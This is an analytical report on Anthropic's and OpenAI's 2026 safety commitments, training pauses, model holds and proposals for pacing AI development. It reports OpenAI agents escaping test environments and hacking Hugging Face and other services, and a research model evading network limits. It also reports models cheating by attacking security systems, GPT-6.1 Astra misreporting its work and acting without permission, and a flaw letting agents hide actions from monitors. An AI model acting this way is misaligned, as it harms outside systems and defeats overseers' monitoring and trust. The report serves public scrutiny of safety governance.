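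Some of Anthropic's decisions did not favour the company. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that they were required. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it said the model had not crossed the threshold. It had promised such reports a few months earlier because it no longer trusted its judgements about that threshold. Some revision was unavoidable, since nobody could have written precise tests in 2023 for abilities that no model had. But outsiders have difficulty judging the revisions because Anthropic sets the threshold, runs the tests and bears the consequences.

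### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

For example, one threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the most likely routes to such a weapon. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter, calling for every frontier developer to make a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not do significantly more harm by using the model or stealing its weights. If Anthropic could meet its own plan but not the recommendation, the old policy's logic would have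 required it to stop, while the new policy leaves the decision open.

Anthropic also added three instruments:

- Frontier Safety Roadmaps set public goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic describes them as goals that it will grade openly, and "not hard commitments".
- Risk Reports assess the danger from the company's models and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes them with redactions and aims to have outsiders review them.
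- Commitments about competitors oblige Anthropic to stay in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

By April, Anthropic reported that it had met two Roadmap goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both steps are useful, but they are much easier than stopping a training run. Later that month, Anthropic strengthened outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can now request external reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

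Anthropic says it dropped the promise because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, later put similar reasoning in numbers. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The argument is valid if the figures are right, but they depend on the company's opinion of its own competence. Every leading developer could hold the same opinion of itself, in which case none would ever stop.

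Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected that many people had relied on the old promise in making important decisions. His article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Flexibility helps if Anthropic makes good decisions, but it gives outsiders little to hold the company to if it does not.

Competition was a foreseeable reason for breaking the promise, and Anthropic's own footnote had allowed for it. The response of governments was harder to foresee. Karnofsky had treated voluntary commitments partly as prototypes for regulation, but California copied the frameworks without the duty to stop. Anthropic may have expected regulation to eventually bind its competitors to a pause clause too, and by 2026 it had reason to doubt this. That does not explain why it dropped the promise before any competitor's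 actions had forced it to.

A promise that depends on competitors can still be useful. If two companies each agree to stop when the other does, neither has to fear losing its position, but each needs a way to check what is happening in the other's laboratories. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, refers to the blog's earlier criticism of Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog had argued that one of them never would.

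### Restraint after the promise

In 2026, Anthropic did hold back models, including Claude Mythos, which had strong hacking abilities. It kept Mythos from general release between February and June but gave a limited group of organisations access. Amodei wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and could have made it possible to disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. In October he estimated that the company had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group still gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

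In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress across the industry. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better security for its weights and better alignment (training that makes a model act as its developers intend). It promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

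Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for capability research, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Safety and security research is exempt once the company confirms that the model is safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait.

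Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the first group came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). These staff would otherwise have been making models more capable or cheaper to run. The company also now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

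*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures catch up. Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models while the company improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the training delay happened. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see the run begin. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

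In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month". It listed this among the risks to investors, since safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. On 30 November, Amodei presented the same delay as an example of responsible development.

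The prospectus makes the announcement more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. The prospectus also makes the announcement less newsworthy, because it shows that the company made the decision at least five weeks before the essay. The only reason for the delay that the blog mentions from the prospectus is protecting the weights from theft, while the essay also gives better alignment as a reason.

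In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, LessWrong readers discussed whether the delay was "safety-washing". One suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a deception after so public a statement. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic lied outright, but a weaker reason to doubt that it described an ordinary scheduling decision in a flattering way, because an employee might see nothing in that to report.

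Smaller research projects and product launches continued during the delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei claimed only to have slowed AI development, not paused it, so these launches don't contradict him. Delaying the training of the next generation would not stop the company from selling models it had already trained. But because the launches continued, customers and investors have so far noticed little change. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is only weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

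A six-week delay could still put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would have only a small effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and the distinction is often unclear. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful for building the next one. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone check the 14 days or to publish a log of how staff used the model. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

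Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle confirm the dates and the log. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company from August to October, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. But in the public version of METR's findings, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Would the old promise have done more?

While Anthropic's promise to pause was in force, the clearest known delay lasted almost a week. In the year it dropped the promise, the company held back Mythos for about four months and delayed a training run by at least six weeks. These delays alone don't show that promises matter less than good intentions.

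The comparison is unfair to the promise, however, because the models of 2026 were far more capable. Since July, Anthropic and other developers had also disclosed that models under test had broken into outside computer systems, and politicians had begun to call for restrictions. Even a company with no safety policy might have become more careful under these conditions. The promise had also already achieved part of its purpose, because it made Anthropic build ASL-3 safeguards that it still uses.

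Mythos shows a weakness of if-then promises, which cover only the dangers people thought of when writing them. Managers with discretion can respond to any danger they notice. The danger with Mythos was hacking, which the 2025 policy listed only as an ability to investigate, without a threshold that would trigger safeguards. The old promise would therefore probably not have required Anthropic to hold the model back.

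Discretion has the opposite weakness. It works only while managers want to be careful, and a binding promise is most valuable when they don't. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response to the November essay, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. The Mythos decision appears to have been both costly and voluntary, though the cost estimate is Amodei's own. The training delay is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to protect its weights from theft.

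A softer policy may also produce more honest measurements. Everyone at the company has a reason to find that a model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it means shutting down a training run. That incentive is weaker if the company only has to publish a report and improve security. In theory, a company could keep the strict consequence and still get honest measurements by having an outside party measure the model.

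### The tests applied

| Test | The promise, 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic's steps since then |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | Fairly strong: thresholds made safeguards due, but Anthropic judged them | Mixed: a review in January, with no published standard for passing it |
| Default | Strong on paper: no safeguards, no training or release. Weak in practice: Anthropic could rewrite the policy | Weak: training starts in January unless Anthropic extends the delay |
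| Use of time | Strong: ASL-3 safeguards ready when first needed | Strong: staff moved, access to sensitive models restricted |
| Present effect | Moderate: regular tests, one short delay, then ASL-3 safeguards | Moderate: a later training run and some held releases, while other research continues |
| Outside check | Weak: mostly the company's own reports | Mixed: evaluators inside the company, but no public check on the dates or the 14 days |
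| Record | Good on safeguards, poor on the promise to pause | Mixed: costly restraint on Mythos, after dropping the promise |

Anthropic's steps since February score highest on use of time, as the British government's did. The low score for the default would improve if Anthropic published the security and alignment standards that its next model must meet and let an embedded evaluator decide whether the model had met them. Training would then stay on hold until someone outside the company agreed that it was safe to start. Some details would have to remain confidential, since a full account of the company's security weaknesses would help thieves.

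Another trigger may be met before the next model arrives. Under the July policy, Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up.

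METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities and compares them with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic can therefore reasonably say that the estimate does not settle whether the company has crossed the policy's threshold. But the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic, which has no unconditional duty to stop even if it decides that it has.

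## OpenAI's risk levels, training pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, formally retained a similar promise to halt development of any model that reached its highest risk level until it had worked out suitable safeguards. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at that level. Between July and October, it also paused parts of its training several times, mostly because its own agents had escaped the environments meant to contain them.

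### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy from December 2023. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

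A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons. A Critical model creates a danger with no precedent, for example by helping an expert design a new pathogen. OpenAI must have safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model it needs them during development, even if it never plans a release. In cybersecurity, the levels work like this:

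| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| During development | Strong security controls | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards and security, then safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
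| Large-scale use inside OpenAI | Safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself | As during development |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |

An appendix gives many examples of safeguards for High models, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, checking users' identities and having a second AI system supervise an agent. It has no such list for Critical models. The 2025 LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical abilities.

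An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, Sam Altman, who is also responsible for OpenAI's commercial success, then decides whether the model is safe enough or designates someone else to decide. He appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

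If a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements for that type of risk. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor did. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

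These conditions are weaker than they look. Once one dangerous model is available, a second may add little further risk, so OpenAI could most easily justify lowering its standards when the danger is already high. Having stronger safeguards than a competitor with none also takes very little. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its case for releasing Astra. It may rarely need to, because the advisory group already considers other companies' releases when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and it can do this without an announcement.

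### From High to Critical in seven months

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to *Strengthening cyber resilience*. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The preparation was useful because OpenAI had begun building the safeguards before it had to apply them.

OpenAI had less warning with Astra. After testing the model over a few days in early August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra.

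OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. One way to meet the threshold is to do this in "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could perhaps have argued that Astra fell short. It chose the stricter classification, which is some evidence against the suspicion that companies always interpret their triggers in their own favour. But the choice restricted OpenAI less than the word "Critical" suggests, because the same announcement declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

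The rollout began two days later. OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else got a version with tighter limits. OpenAI warned that the limits might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

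### Why a Critical model could go on sale

The 2025 framework does not ban the release of Critical models. The level describes what a model can do with its refusals largely removed, while the release decision depends on the danger that remains with safeguards in place. A model capable of breaking into a power company's network could still qualify for release if users could not get it to do so and it would not do so on its own.

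OpenAI therefore had to make a case on both points. In tests that tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including classifiers that screen conversations and tighter limits on suspicious accounts, have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, and one simulation does not establish how Astra behaves elsewhere, particularly since models can sometimes recognise a test. The framework also sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, so outsiders cannot tell from the results whether Astra should have passed.

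It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It continued some Astra training and testing after 7 August, under stricter controls. But it had not yet classified the model as Critical, and by 18 August it had described new requirements for isolation, monitoring and alignment. The rule requires OpenAI to specify a Critical standard, but not to publish it or get anyone else's agreement. OpenAI can reasonably claim to have followed the rule's wording.

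OpenAI did not do what its framework had led readers to expect. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and had apparently not published a new version by early December. OpenAI did rewrite its Model Spec on 29 October, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains that this document sets out how models should behave, not when OpenAI should stop building them.

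OpenAI defined the Critical safeguards while a valuable model was on hold until they were ready. If it had set the standard in 2025, outsiders could have compared Astra with requirements written without Astra in mind. Anthropic, by contrast, published its plans for ASL-3 defences seven months before it needed them.

### Four pauses and a cancelled release

In July, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before restarting it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), most of the longer pauses involved reinforcement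 learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task.

| Measure | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer training pause | July incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring |
| Astra restrictions | Possible Critical ability | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, varying by task | Each task meets the standard |
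| Hold on the largest run | July incident and early results from Astra | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| September pause | A research model gained limited internet access on 20 September | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Flaws repaired, monitoring and shutdown improved |
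| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release of that model | Permanent for this version | None |

Only the Astra restrictions followed mainly from a written threshold. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. After an incident, it requires only a review of safeguards that seem not to be working. OpenAI therefore went beyond its written policy when it stopped training in the summer and again in September. The hold on the largest run resulted from both a written threshold and an incident.

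The framework missed the danger that materialised in July. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not classified any earlier model as Critical, so the agents that broke out were at most High. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but before July its monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. The threshold focused attention on a model's capabilities, when the immediate problem was a lack of protection around models OpenAI already considered manageable.

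OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious type is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Because this expense is continuing, it is better evidence than a two-week pause that OpenAI has changed its priorities. Heath (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

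Despite these measures, a research model got around its network restrictions on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. This time, before resuming training, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had found, then reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

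The word "trivially" leaves open the possibility of a more difficult escape. No test can prove that a system has no flaws, but OpenAI did not publish a standard for how difficult an escape must be before training may continue. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

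### GPT-6.1 Astra and the releases that followed

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways (reported in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said this model was not among those it had paused the week before, and it hoped to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

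This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI giving up a product because of safety tests. No outsider forced the decision, and OpenAI did not attribute it to a threshold. Altman said on CNBC that it was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and product quality can both explain the decision, since customers also dislike an agent that misreports its work. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but safety staff distrusted. Mowshowitz praised the decision, noting that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and that OpenAI was in a position to skip a version.

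On 5 November, five weeks after training resumed, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for agents working in cybersecurity, the field in which Astra had reached Critical. Four days later, it announced Control Room, a faster system for stopping AI workloads. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists both announcements. Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

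On 18 November, OpenAI set out its new procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has begun to prepare safety cases. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, but this wording does not commit it to involving either.

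### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. The review is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI has closed them.

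On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will place six people in OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

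Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Readers should therefore be able to tell where important evidence is missing.

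In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised on 12 September. Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from the stronger promise. Restricting access to what a task requires is ordinary security practice, but it also makes problems nobody thought to ask about harder for assessors to find.

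### Is slowing down enough?

OpenAI says it slows down whenever its safeguards fall behind its models, and that this has caused considerable cost and delay. Its critics reply that it should not have needed the incidents to learn to do so. California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that revealed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations yet. As a result of its own review, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

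Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party approved its safeguards. OpenAI said it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry. The order would require OpenAI to persuade a third party that its safeguards are good enough before continuing, a decision OpenAI now makes itself.

Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly objects that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise the incidents. He would allow training only if OpenAI could guarantee that it would not interfere with other people's systems. A literal guarantee would probably stop most training of capable agents, because nobody can prove software secure. But Heelan identifies an unfairness in OpenAI's approach, since the company benefits from continuing while outsiders bear some of the risk.

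The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### The tests applied

| Test | The rule on Critical models | The 2026 pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | Mixed: a defined threshold, but no published standard for the safeguards | Mixed: general conditions for resuming, which OpenAI judged |
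| Default | Strong on paper: development halts. Weak in practice: OpenAI decides when it has done enough | Fairly strong: work stayed stopped until OpenAI chose to restart it |
| Use of time | Weak before August 2026, strong afterwards | Strong: isolation, monitoring and repairs |
| Present effect | Moderate: safeguards strengthened, advanced cyber functions restricted | Strong: training stopped, though briefly |
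| Outside check | Weak: OpenAI tests the model and judges the result | Mixed: real flaws found, repairs not verified |
| Record | Mixed: a strict classification, but no updated framework before it | Mixed: prompt pauses, but a second failure soon after the first |

OpenAI's pauses had a better default than Anthropic's training delay, which ends in January unless the company extends it. OpenAI's work stayed on hold until somebody decided it could resume. Both companies make that decision themselves, but an employee who wants more time can get it more easily when the pause continues by default.

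It is unclear whether the rule on Critical models is legally binding, or whether California could fine OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking its promise to halt. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet California and EU requirements. It describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them.

A published Critical standard would improve the scores for next step and outside check. It would matter most for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI's threshold includes a model that can fully automate AI research. The framework requires a halt there too, but doesn't describe the safeguards that would allow work to continue. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were adequate about three and a half weeks after its first warning about the model. It could have less time to make that decision about a model that speeds up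 the development of its successors.

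## Proposals to limit the speed of AI development by rule

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in 2026, but each company decided for itself when to stop and restart. Many people in the industry want governments to be able to set the pace for everyone. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The 1,171 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

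The statement's signatories ask for the option to slow down, but do not yet ask anyone to use it. They doubt that any company will go first, because its competitors would gain. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing a training run.

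In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory tests for four kinds of danger and government power to block releases. By September, he also wanted to slow the improvement of the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his position changed because companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving like that could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

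There is some evidence for his first reason. According to Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement*, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in one open-ended project on AI safety, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. One project can't establish when AI will be able to do research without people.

In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law:

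1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents recursive self-improvement without human involvement.
5. The law paces the frontier of AI more generally.

The government could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they follow the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The FRONTIER Act introduced in July would instead limit what states can add.

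### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Anton Leicht, a policy writer at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks politicians will want to slow AI down soon, and that in a crisis they will use crude methods, such as shutting down a company, if nobody has prepared better ones. His *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) sorts better methods into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, such as compute. Safety gates let development continue only after a company meets a safety standard. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time.

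He also separates pacing from safety regulation. Someone could oppose detailed safety rules and still want slower progress, because it would give network defenders more time to prepare for each new model. Slower progress might also spare the industry a harsher crackdown later.

The proposals of late 2026 only partly fit these types. Amodei calls his waiting period a speed limit, but it restricts an input, the help researchers get from the newest models. No proposal so far measures progress directly and caps it at a fixed rate.

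| Proposal | What someone has to measure | Who would enforce it | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | End of training, and which model each research job uses | A government agency | Many small upgrades |
| Compute cap | Share of compute spent on capability research | An independent auditor, then a regulator | Hidden or mislabelled computing |
| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts text | The developers themselves, at first | Improving the model after pretraining |
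| Safety case | Strength of an argument that the model is safe | Outside auditors or a regulator | A lenient auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether the company does what it claims | The evaluators report, and others act | Restricted access |

### A waiting period for new models

Under Amodei's fourth principle, a company that finishes training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities must wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. During the wait, the company can keep doing capability research with older models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version.

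Researchers would work with slightly outdated tools. If the length of the tasks models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, the longest tasks a 60- to 90-day-old model can complete will be about 30% to 40% shorter than those the newest model can. That is a real handicap, but researchers would still have better tools than they had half a year earlier.

To enforce the wait, an agency would need to know when training ended and which model worked on which research job, and both can be unclear. Companies improve their models continually, so a company could release a series of upgrades, none of which is "significantly" better than the last. It could also use a nearly finished model for research before training officially ends, train an older, permitted model on the new one's answers, or describe capability research as safety research.

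A well-written law could close some of these gaps, for example by covering unfinished versions and counting small upgrades together. Software could help too. Tech Trenches compares the 14-day rule to written instructions for a coding agent and prefers restrictions built into the code. One of its author's agents ignored its written instructions twice. A company could block the new model's access to the computers used for capability research until the wait is over. An evaluator could then inspect the block, which is easier than judging the purpose of thousands of jobs.

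### Capping the compute for capability research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it, prefers to limit how much computing goes into capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, start with disclosure, in three steps:

1. The company logs every job on its AI chips, with details such as who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how many chip-hours.
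2. AI systems and staff classify the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The company converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its computing power is idle.
3. The company publishes the share that goes to each use, and an independent auditor verifies it.

The company then moves computing power from capability research to other uses. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a hypothetical company:

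| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%. Customer traffic also counts towards capability if the company later trains on it, which probably explains why Larsen and Dean put the total for capability after the change at 20%.

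If the company had 100,000 identical chips, it would move 45,000 out of capability research. About 32,000 would go to customers, 7,000 to classifiers and 7,000 to safety and other research (figures are rounded). Because the company would have more to sell, a cap should cost it less than a pause that left the chips idle. Safety research would nearly triple, but customers would get more than four times as many of the transferred chips as safety researchers.

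How much a shift of computing to safety slows development depends on where the computing comes from. If the company took the same 7,000 chips from serving customers, safety research would grow just as much, but capability research would continue at full speed. A rule that only required companies to devote more computing to safety would therefore not be a pacing rule, though it might still be worth having.

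A cap expressed as a share also weakens as companies grow. Once this company had 3.4 times as many chips, 19% of them would equal the number it originally used for capability research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a cap without this problem. It would limit spending on research compute to a fixed amount, either 10% of all compute spending at the end of 2026 or zero, however many data centres a company built.

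Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but companies could game them fairly easily. They could rent chips through another firm, leave some jobs out of the log or classify them generously. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capability research precisely and that many cases are borderline. Their broad definition helps, because a company gains nothing by pointing out that its research is also useful for safety.

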